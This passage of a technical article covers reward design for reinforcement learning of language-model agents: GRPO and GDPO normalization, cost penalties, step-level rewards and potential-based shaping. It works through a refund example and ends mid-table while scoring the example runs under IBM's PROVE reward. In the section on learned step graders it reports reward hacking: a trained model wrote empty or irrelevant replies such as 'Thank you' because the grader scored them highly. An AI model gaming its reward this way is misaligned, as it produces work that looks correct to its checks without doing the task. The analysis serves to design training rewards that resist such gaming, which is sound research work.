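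Chang and colleagues avoid the problem with *DAPO*, which skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Their model reached the same accuracy after 50 updates with *DAPO* as after 250 with GRPO. They credit much of this difference to *DAPO*'s separate penalty for overlong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping groups. Changing $\beta$ still had an effect under GRPO, presumably because many groups contained both right and wrong answers. The lower setting gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length than the higher one.

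### Reinforcing the cheapest failure

If every run fails, the summed rewards again differ only in cost. In a group with runs C and D, run C gets an advantage of +1 and run D gets −1 at any positive $\lambda$, so the update reinforces run C's false message to the customer.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a length penalty of up to 0.3, applied to both right and wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and its answers shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, its accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

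Lee and colleagues also gave correct answers a bonus for brevity and varied the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers. Even at a weight of 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 65.8%. They attribute this to the reinforcement of short failures, but the evidence is less clear than for the simple penalty. Their printed formula subtracts most from the shortest wrong answers, which would favour long failures. One of two training runs without any length term for wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6%, while the other ended at 84.4%. They suggest that the advantages grow without limit as lengths converge, but in a group of $G$ runs no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for their groups of 16.

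Wang (2026) ran a stronger test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, training agents on simulated household tasks. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small extra reward at each step if the agent predicted its next observation more accurately than it had predicted the previous one. When all runs fail, the coefficient on this extra reward cancels just as a cost penalty's does. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agent's final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Its predictions became almost perfect because it settled into situations where little changed.

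Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level without the extra reward. However, magnification alone doesn't always cause a collapse. Wang's agents also had a small penalty for invalid actions, which GRPO magnified in the same way, but they didn't collapse when this penalty was the only extra term.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes another problem with adding rewards before normalizing them, which is that different gaps in reward can produce the same advantages. Suppose correctness and validity are each worth 1 point, and run A earns both. If the only other run is D, which is valid but wrong, the totals are 2 and 1. If the other run instead has a malformed call and no refund, the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, although run A is better only on correctness in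 the first and on both criteria in the second.

With two such rewards and two runs, there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO maps the pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) to the same advantages, and the three pairs with equal totals to zero. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that continuous rewards have the same problem. If the other runs stay fixed, a run's advantage depends only on the total of its rewards, not on how much each reward contributes.

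GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. It normalizes each reward $r_k$ within the group and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation, and $w_k$ is its weight. The training code then rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Without this step, training sometimes failed. In the refund example, run A's advantage becomes +1 against run D and +2 against the run that earns neither point. (The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

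Separate normalization doesn't preserve every difference between runs. In one of the paper's examples, two runs earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The paper states that GDPO produces non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues first tested GDPO with *ToolRL*'s correctness score and a reward for the right output format. They trained each model five times on 4,000 tool-calling examples. On BFCL V3, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 39.2% to 40.9% for one with 3 billion. The smaller model's share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that had worked for Wang's agents, accuracy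 was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

GDPO and GRPO were each used to train a 7B model on coding problems, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for correct solutions of at most 4,000 tokens. The GDPO model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than the GRPO model on four benchmarks, with about the same share of overlong answers. When a third reward was added for code that compiled and ran without an error, the two models passed nearly the same share of tests, but the GDPO model had fewer overlong answers and fewer compile or runtime errors on every benchmark. On CodeContests, for example, 15.8% of its answers were overlong and 2.5% had errors, compared with 19.3% and 3.9% for the GRPO model. The third reward didn't always improve correctness, though. On Taco, the GDPO model's test pass rate was 48.4% without it and 45.1% with it.

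### Lower weights or a stricter condition

The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and models learned to satisfy it within about 100 updates while their accuracy dropped. A 1.5B model trained with GDPO recovered to 29.4% on the 2024 AIME, close to its original 29.8%, but scored 23.1% when trained with GRPO. For the two larger models, GDPO was 2 to 3 points more accurate than GRPO on the AIME and up to one point better or worse on the other four benchmarks.

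The researchers then tried to make a 7B model give priority to correctness. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and, in brackets, the share of answers above 4,000 tokens:

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For any short answer | 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| For any short answer | 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
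| Only for correct short answers | 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| Only for correct short answers | 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Halving the weight changed little. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit. With GDPO at full weight, therefore, only the conditional reward improved both figures.

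The condition removes the reward for short wrong answers. It also makes the length reward identical to the correctness reward when every answer in a group is short enough, so GDPO counts correctness twice. Lowering the weight of the length reward does neither. It reduces the gain from brevity, but a short wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a long wrong one.

### What separate normalization distorts

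With GDPO, the weight of a cost penalty matters even when all runs are correct. With a weight of 0.25, a group containing only runs A and B gives them advantages of +0.25 and −0.25 before the batch-wide rescaling. But normalizing each reward separately discards the size of the differences, so run B's advantage would still be −0.25 if it had made four calls instead of nine.

GDPO can also fail in the same way as the summed reward. If correctness and calls have equal weights and every run is penalized for its calls, the advantages for the four refund runs are +1.23, −0.61, +0.15 and −0.77. The update again discourages run B's correct refund and reinforces run C. Changing the penalty per call has no effect, because normalization cancels it even in a mixed group. The designer has to change the weight applied after normalization. With a weight of 0.25 on calls, run B's advantage is +0.60 and run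 C's is −0.71.

Rewards that the model has almost learned cause a similar distortion. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) give a four-run example in which one reward varies by only ±0.05, which they regard as noise. Normalization enlarges this to ±1.41, close to the +1.73 that the only run to earn the other reward receives for it. The noise is then enough to rank a different run first.

Adding rewards also reduces the influence of each one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records four attempts to train with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a reward that gated the extra terms on correctness. It attributes two of the failures, including one with five separate rewards, to diluted signals. The other two involved a crash or unstable training and a lack of memory, so they are weaker evidence against separate normalization.

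### Adjusting weights during training

He and colleagues shift weight towards rewards that still vary. For each reward, their method divides the standard deviation over the whole batch by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, $\text{CV}_k$. The reward's weight is its share of the total:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

Suppose 20% of runs are correct and 95% are valid. The coefficients of variation are then 2 for correctness and 0.23 for validity, so correctness gets 90% of the weight and validity gets 10%. With GDPO, the method multiplies these weights by the number of rewards to keep the overall scale the same.

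The measured gains from the adjustment are small. On a newer version of BFCL, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. The 3B model gained 0.1 points with GRPO and 1.0 points with GDPO. Before the adjustment, GDPO was slightly worse than GRPO at 3B (35.6% against 36.3%), unlike in Liu, Dong and colleagues' tests.

This method is also awkward for costs, because the coefficient of variation depends on where zero is on the scale. Suppose half of an agent's runs use three calls and half use nine, and the reward is the number of unused calls. Lowering the limit from 20 calls to 10 raises the coefficient from 0.21 to 0.75, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

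A constraint ties the weight to a target instead. The designer defines a violation, such as using more than four calls, and chooses the share of runs $d$ that may commit it. After each batch, the training code compares $d$ with the actual share $v$ and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(v - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In the refund group only run B exceeds four calls, so $v$ is 25%. If $d$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 0.1, the price of a violation rises by 0.02. Once fewer than 5% of runs exceed the limit, the price starts to fall. The designer no longer has to guess $\lambda$, but run C still satisfies the limit, so correctness needs enough weight of its own.

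*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO distorts the penalty weight $\lambda_k$ for violation $k$ if the rewards are added before normalization. The effective weight becomes $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that violation and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined reward. A rare violation has a small standard deviation, so it gets little weight. Raising $\lambda_k$ also changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the effective weight of every other part of the reward. The paper's method normalizes each part first, as GDPO does, and then applies the current penalty weights.

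They tested it on GSM8K with the usual roles reversed, making short answers the objective and correctness, format and whole-number answers the constraints. A 7B model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for GDPO. Its answers were about twice as long (257 tokens against 127), so weaker pressure for brevity may account for part of the difference. Keeping the same constraints but normalizing after adding the terms together lowered accuracy to 73.1%.

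In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues also compared constraints with a product that gave a score of 0 for any collision, departure from the drivable area or similar violation. Reinforcement learning directly on this product lowered the model's score on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612. They attribute the drop to lost training signal, because a single violation cancels all other credit. With violations treated as constraints, the model scored 0.774 on the same measure, but its progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796.

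Lee and colleagues give an adjustable bonus for brevity only to correct answers. The bonus grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by at least two points over the last 100 updates. The length target also changes during training, following the recent average length of correct answers. On MATH-500, their model scored 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens than before training, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

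## Giving reward to individual steps

GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage, so it can single out one step only by comparing runs that differ mainly in that step, as runs A and D do. Long runs rarely differ in only one step. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps led to the score.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys methods of credit assignment and says agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software engineering setup, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run gets a single score and fails because of a bad call at turn 3, the update discourages dozens of sound later actions as strongly as the bad call. Zhang also describes agents that began repeating themselves when trained on whole-run scores, because the updates were too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

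### Checking every move with a program

In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used their method, Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR), to train a 4-billion-parameter model on three games in which a program can evaluate every move.

| Game | What the program computes | A move scores 1 if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku with 40 blank cells | The puzzle's only solution | The digit matches the solution |
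| Minesweeper, 5 × 5 cells with five mines | The probability of a mine in each hidden cell | It reveals a cell with the lowest probability, or flags a certain mine |
| Tic-tac-toe | An estimated value for each move, from 10,000 simulated games | The move has the highest estimate |

The Minesweeper probabilities are exact. The program lists $\Omega(s)$, the set of all mine arrangements that fit the numbers revealed so far, and counts how many of them put a mine in cell $c$:

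$$P(\text{mine at } c \mid s) = \frac{|\{\omega \in \Omega(s) : c \text{ is a mine in } \omega\}|}{|\Omega(s)|}$$

Each update uses 128 runs. At turn $t$, the training code compares a run's score with the scores at the same turn in all the runs still in progress:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t + \delta}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation for that turn, and $\delta$ is a small constant. If 96 of the 128 runs make a correct fifth move, those 96 moves get an advantage of about +0.58 and the other 32 moves get about −1.73. A correct move gets a positive advantage even if the run later fails.

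Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the 128 runs start from different boards, so a move can score worse than moves in other runs just because its position was harder. A move's advantage also excludes later rewards, so only the verifier can account for the move's later effects, as the tic-tac-toe program does by simulating the rest of the game.

After 100 updates, the results were:

| Training | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved | Tic-tac-toe, moving first | Tic-tac-toe, moving second |
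| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.9% | 0.8% | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| Outcome reward | 48.4% | 3.9% | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Step scores from repeated continuations | 34.7% | 2.3% | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| VPR | 56.3% | 10.4% | −0.09 | −0.11 |

The tic-tac-toe figures are average results against a strong opponent, and the best achievable average is 0. VPR did best on every measure, but the outcome reward alone produced about 85% of VPR's improvement on Sudoku. On Minesweeper, VPR solved more than twice as many boards as the outcome reward, although the average completion rate rose only from 77.3% to 80.3%. The paper's error margins come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't include differences between training runs.

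Training on the games also slightly improved performance on other tasks. The untrained model averaged 60.9% on seven reasoning benchmarks, the models trained with outcome rewards 61.2% to 61.5%, and the VPR models 62.2% to 62.6%. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Sudoku training with VPR raised accuracy from 43.1% to 50.2%. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, success rose from 24.2% to 28.6% after Minesweeper training with VPR, compared with 26.2% for the outcome reward. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, no model succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. Several gains are within the noise. For example, the rise from 30.0% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluations.

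When Yuan, Xu and colleagues cut the search they used as a step verifier for tic-tac-toe from 10,000 simulated games to 100, the trained model played worse than the untrained one, averaging −0.48 when moving first and −0.52 when moving second. Its accuracy also fell on all seven reasoning benchmarks, to an average of 58.5%. With 1,000 simulated games, most of the benefit returned, with averages of −0.13 moving first, −0.15 moving second and 61.9% on the benchmarks. The researchers didn't report how often each version of the search misjudged a move, so the experiment doesn't establish how accurate a step verifier has to be.

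### How the outcome signal shrinks with length

Yuan, Xu and colleagues support the method with three propositions about a simplified version of it, without GRPO's normalization or clipping.

The first assumes that the verifier accepts exactly the best actions and that the positions $s$ come from a fixed distribution $d$. The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d,\ a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal{V}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

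where $\mathcal{V}$ is the verdict, 1 or 0, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Rejected moves contribute nothing, so the update is the same as training the model to imitate its own accepted moves. In a real game the positions aren't fixed, because a better player reaches different ones.

The second proposition limits the error that verifier mistakes can cause. If the verifier disagrees with a perfect one on a share $\bar\epsilon$ of moves, and no $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is longer than $G$, the expected update is off by at most $G\bar\epsilon$. This limit applies to the average over turns, and for a sum over turns it can grow with the length of the run, according to the paper's appendix. The share $\bar\epsilon$ also depends on the policy, so it can rise during training if the agent learns moves that the verifier wrongly accepts.

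The third compares step rewards with outcome rewards as runs get longer. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and succeeds only if all of them are right. One parameter controls $p$ through the logistic function. Let $a_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gradient of its log-probability is then $a_t - p$. With a reward for each step, the expected contribution of a step is

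$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_t - p)^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

With an outcome reward, it is the covariance between success and $a_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{k} a_k \cdot (a_t - p)\Big] = p^T - p^{T+1} = p^T(1-p).$$

Over a whole run of $T$ steps, the step signal is $T p(1-p)$ and the outcome signal is $T p^T(1-p)$, which is $p^{T-1}$ times the step signal. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 20-step run succeeds at every step 12% of the time, and the step and outcome signals are 1.8 and 0.24. With 100 steps, the outcome signal is about 34,000 times smaller than the step signal. For a refund that takes three calls, the outcome signal is 81% of the step signal, so step rewards would add little.

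The Sudoku results suggest that the disadvantage of outcome rewards is less severe in practice. The untrained model solved about 3.9% of puzzles, the same as a model that filled each of 40 cells correctly 92.2% of the time. By this formula, its outcome signal would be 24 times weaker than its step signal, yet training with outcome rewards raised its success rate to 48.4%. The gap narrows as the model improves, and at 98% per cell the outcome signal is almost half as strong as the step signal. The researchers also used Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates according to their recent size, so a small signal does less harm than a noisy one. The outcome signal also need not weaken exponentially if an agent can recover from mistakes or a partly finished task has some value, because the formula assumes that every step has to be right.

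### Estimating a step's value from continuations

Most tasks have no solver that can judge each move. An older alternative is to stop a run after some step, let the model finish it many times, and count the successes. If $h_t$ is the run up to that point and $R_k$ is the outcome of the $k$-th continuation, the estimated value is

$$V(h_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

A step's score can be the change in this value from the previous step. If six of eight continuations succeed after the agent looks up order 1182, and none succeed after it then issues the refund as store credit, the refund call scores −0.75.

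Zhang traces this approach to *Math-Shepherd* (2024), which marked a reasoning step as correct if enough continuations from it reached the right answer. *OmegaPRM* (2024) searched the possible continuations more efficiently. *VinePPO* (2025) used the average result of the continuations directly in training and did better than its baselines on two sets of mathematics problems.

However, the estimates are noisy. In the 20-step example, getting the first step right raises the chance of success only from 12.2% to 13.5%, while an estimate from 100 continuations is typically off by about three percentage points. This may explain why the method did worse than an outcome reward on Sudoku. Yuan, Xu and colleagues used 100 continuations per step, or up to 4,000 for a 40-move run. To save computation, they had the model produce these without its usual written reasoning. Even with that reasoning, the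 untrained model solved few puzzles, so most early estimates were probably close to zero, whichever digit the agent had just written. Using a stronger model for the continuations might have given a better baseline.

Agents also have to continue from the same situation, which means restoring the database as well as the conversation text. A simulated shop can be restored this way, but a real payment service can't undo a refund for each continuation. Zhang shows that recorded text alone may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an unrecorded fact determines which of two tools an agent uses, and every recorded run succeeds. One tool might work in all cases and the other in only half of them, but the records don't show which is better.

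Other methods avoid extra continuations. *SPRO* (2025), as Zhang describes it, removes one step from a solution and measures how much the probability of a correct answer falls. Run B's repeated lookups would get no reward under this method. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) mentions methods that compare actions when several runs reach the same state. Runs A and D are in the same state after their two lookups, so such a method could compare their refund calls directly, but this comparison is impossible when no two runs reach the same state.

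### Learned step graders

A learned step grader, or process reward model, predicts a score for each step. Developers trained early graders on human judgements, such as those in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions with a label for every step. *Math-Shepherd* replaced the human labels with estimates from continuations.

The graders worked well for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The grader's picks were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. But it scored only 57.5 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, and that was the best result at the time.

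Learned graders had a poor reputation as training rewards by then. DeepSeek had listed them among its unsuccessful attempts while developing R1. They are still used because many steps are hard to check with a program. In a survey of work up to July 2026, Zhang examined 42 papers in full, 32 of which proposed ways to deal with such steps. Zhang treats a grader's scores as predictions until someone has tested them by continuing runs or changing steps.

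Grading every step needn't take much more computation. Jin and colleagues used a small model to judge each inference their data agent drew, and kept total computation within about 1.3 times that of sampling runs with an outcome reward alone.

### Sum, average or minimum

If the training code needs one number per run, it has to combine the step scores. Suppose a call scores 1 if it executes and 0 if it returns an error:

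| Run | Sum | Average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: three successful calls | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B: nine successful calls | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| One successful call and one failed call | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same two calls plus eight harmless ones | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A failed lookup, then the three reference calls | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

As with the validity bonuses, summing step rewards encourages extra calls, while averaging them lets harmless calls dilute a failure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can also encourage an agent to delay finishing the task. Jin and colleagues average their inference scores, with +1 for a supported inference and −0.5 for an unsupported one, so a single safe inference gets the same reward as ten supported ones.

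Using the minimum makes padding less effective but discourages exploration, because after the first error nothing the agent does can raise that part of the reward. In the last row, the agent mistypes an email address, corrects it and refunds the card, but scores the same as an agent whose calls all failed. Run C has no calls, so it has no average or minimum, and the programmer has to choose a value, which would give the agent a perfect score for doing nothing if it were set to 1.

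Cheng and colleagues compared using the sum of step scores with using the minimum while training a 7B model on mathematics. Their minimum method gives the lowest step score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and zero to later steps. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. The grader had given high scores to introductory remarks about how to approach a problem, so the model learned to write these without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a verifiable outcome reward. The minimum also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as the outcome reward in about 30% as many updates.

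Cheng and colleagues found that the minimum only postponed reward hacking, although *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that it suppresses it. Around update 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The grader reads from left to right, so when it scored these steps highly, it had no information that a solution would not follow. Every experiment that relied on the grader alone eventually had this problem.

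Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. Almost all of this model's five-point lead over the model trained with the outcome reward came from AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. The two models scored similarly on the other four benchmarks.

VPR doesn't combine its scores at all, because it computes a separate advantage for each turn.

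### Bonuses that don't change the best policy

A designer may want to reward progress without changing what the agent should ultimately do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point and earned the bonus again on every lap.

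Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that prevents this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that represents progress, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\gamma = 1$ means no discount. An agent that rides away from the goal now loses what it gained by riding towards it.

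The proof is short when $\gamma = 1$ and the run has a fixed limit on its length. Over a run with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is always 0, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run starts. Every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a discount, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the same argument applies.

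In the refund task, the potential could rise by 0.2 when the agent finds the customer and by another 0.2 when it looks up the order, then return to 0 at the end. Run A would receive +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, plus 1 for the correct refund. Run B's repeated lookups would add nothing, and runs C and D would both end with 0.

Ordinary milestone bonuses can change which route scores best, even if the agent can earn each one only once. Suppose every call costs 0.1 and the shop doesn't require the customer lookup. Refunding the card in two calls then scores 0.8, and the three-call route scores 0.7. A permanent bonus of 0.2 for each lookup changes these scores to 1.0 and 1.1, so the longer route scores higher. With the potential, the bonuses cancel and the scores stay at 0.8 and 0.7.

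The guarantee holds only if the potential returns to 0 at the end of every run, including failed ones. If it stayed at 0.4, run D would keep 0.4 for its wrong refund. The potential must also depend on the state rather than on a favoured action. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves that a bonus for an action such as checking one's work can change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the task, only bonuses of the potential form are guaranteed not to change it.

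The guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent will find the best policy or learn it faster. Wiewiora (2011) proves that for a class of learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action, adding the bonuses has the same effect as starting from different estimates. The potential therefore helps if it gives the agent good starting estimates, but slows learning if the agent has to unlearn bad ones.

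With GRPO, the bonuses have no effect if the training code adds them into one score per run. All runs of a task start in the same state, so the bonuses shift their scores by the same amount and the advantages don't change. They matter only if each step has its own advantage, for example one based on the reward from that step onwards. For outcome $R$, that reward is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the refund call gets 0.6 in run A and −0.4 in run D. The most useful potential is close to the expected reward from that state, which can also be estimated by running repeated continuations.

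A language model can supply the potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system that adds a language model's feedback to its reward should use this form or justify a different one. It contrasts this with earlier systems in which a model wrote the reward code directly, so a mistake in the code could change the best policy. A mistaken potential can slow training but does not change the best policy.

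### Do step checks force one solution on the agent?

Step rewards can train the agent to follow the designer's route and penalize other correct ones. Reference-call matching has this problem, since it gave the two-call refund a lower score than run D's store credit. Whether other step checks have it depends on how many actions they accept.

The Sudoku check lets an agent fill the blank cells in any order, so there are an enormous number of ways to complete a puzzle and score 1 on every move. But each puzzle has only one solution, so Sudoku can't show how a step check would work on tasks with several acceptable results. The Minesweeper check accepts every cell tied for the lowest risk, but it considers only the next move. If one cell has a 20% risk and another has a 21% risk but would reveal much more about the board, the check rejects the second, even when it offers the better chance of winning.

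Tic-tac-toe comes closest to the problem in the objection. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, but estimates from simulated games rarely tie, so the check probably accepts only one of them. The model still came close to the best possible result, so rejecting the other moves did little harm in this game. It could do more harm to an agent that needs a second approach when the first one fails.

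Yi and Song compared learning when to take a step with requiring it in every run. They trained a small controller that decides when a language model should look up information, draft, check, revise or submit, and rewarded only the final result. On customer service tasks adapted from an earlier version of τ²-bench, the trained controller checked its work before submitting in 17.2% of runs, up from none before training, and the average score rose from 33.7% to 51.9%. Making the original system check before every submission raised the score by only 0.1 points. The controller could also change its other decisions during training, so better-timed checks may not explain the whole gain.

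## A complete reward computed on the example runs

PROVE (Programmatic Rewards On Verified Environments) is a training system for tool-using agents that IBM Research published in June 2026. A program computes its entire reward, which covers correctness, validity and computational cost, without a judge model. Abdelaziz and colleagues give every formula and weight, so readers can calculate the rewards for the refund runs by hand.

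### The servers and the training tasks

The agent practises on 20 simulated services, including a bank, an email account, a shop and a smart home, which together offer 343 tools. It reaches them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to find and call tools. The services keep the changes the agent makes, so a bank transfer can fail if earlier transfers have left too little money in the account. Each run has its own session, so runs in the same group can't affect each other.

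A pipeline of programs and language models writes the tasks in four steps:

1. A model looks at every pair of tools on a server and decides whether one needs the other's output or has to run first for some other reason. From these dependencies the pipeline draws chains of two to five tools.
2. A program asks the live server for real account numbers, names and other entries. The model that writes the user's request may mention only these, because calls about invented accounts would fail.
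3. A teacher model, Gemma-4-31B-it, carries out the request on the live server over two or three turns. If a call fails, it can correct the parameters, try another tool or give up.
4. The pipeline replays the calls, discards conversations with too many errors, and removes near-duplicates.

To make some tasks harder, the pipeline also adds three to eight unrelated tools to 40% of them and omits a required detail from a fifth of the requests. The final set has 13,517 examples, of which 10,895 are ordinary conversations. In another 1,500, the pipeline hides a tool that the task needs, so the agent should ask or explain the problem. The remaining 1,122 come from existing datasets, and the agent should call no tools in them. They have a separate reward of 1 for no calls and 0 otherwise.

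A model therefore wrote the reference calls, and the replay can't catch a mistake like run D's. Other pipelines guard against such mistakes. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws a chain of real calls from more than 100,000 stored responses from Booking.com, then has a model write a request that fits the calls. Because the calls come first, they can't be based on a misreading of the request, though the request can still describe them badly. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates several solutions to each task, keeps the best one, deletes its redundant calls and marks the arguments whose values don't matter.

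### The five terms

PROVE's reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{val}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{cov}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{arg}}$$

**Validity** gives each of the agent's $n$ calls a third of a point for an existing tool name, a third for having all required parameters with the right types, and a third for running without an error:

$$R_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{name}_i + \text{parameters}_i + \text{execution}_i}{3}$$

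**Coverage** is the share of the reference calls $G$ that the agent made in a permissible order. If $\mu(g)$ is the position of the agent's call that matches reference call $g$, and $E$ is the set of dependencies, then

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \mathbb{1}[g \text{ has a match}] \prod_{(j,g)\in E} \mathbb{1}[\mu(j) < \mu(g)].$$

The product removes the credit for a call if something the call depends on is missing or comes after it. To match a reference call, a call must use the same tool and include all of the reference call's parameter names, but its values can differ.

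**Efficiency** charges for calls above a budget $b$, which grows with the number of reference calls:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ n-b)}{b}, \qquad b = |G| + \lceil \beta\,|G| \rceil$$

Both the penalty strength $\alpha$ and the slack $\beta$ are 0.5.

**Tool names** is the share of the agent's calls that use any tool from the reference:

$$R_{\text{name}} = \frac{\text{calls to tools that appear in the reference}}{n}$$

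**Argument values** looks at the set $M$ of pairs that coverage has matched, and averages the share of values that agree:

$$R_{\text{arg}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c,g)\in M} \frac{\text{arguments of } c \text{ with the same value as in } g}{\text{arguments of } g}$$

The first two terms come from Cheng, Liu and colleagues, who found that neither was enough alone. Their model completed 37.5% of turns before training and 52.1% after training with both terms. With validity alone, it made sound individual calls but stopped completing sequences, and it completed 32.2% of turns. With coverage alone, it called the right tools in the right order but with bad arguments, and it completed 37.5%, the same as before training. They trained and tested on the same 100 requests, so these figures don't show how well the model would do on new tasks. In their version, a sixth of each call's validity score depended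 on matching the reference values exactly. PROVE's validity term doesn't check for this match, and wrong values affect only the term with the smallest weight.

### Scoring runs A to D

The reference has three calls, so the budget is $3 + \lceil 1.5 \rceil = 5$. Run B makes nine calls, so its penalty is 0.8 times the penalty strength, or 0.4. In run D, both lookups match the reference but only one of the refund's two arguments does, so $R_{\text{arg}}$ is $(1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83$.

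| Term | Weight | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
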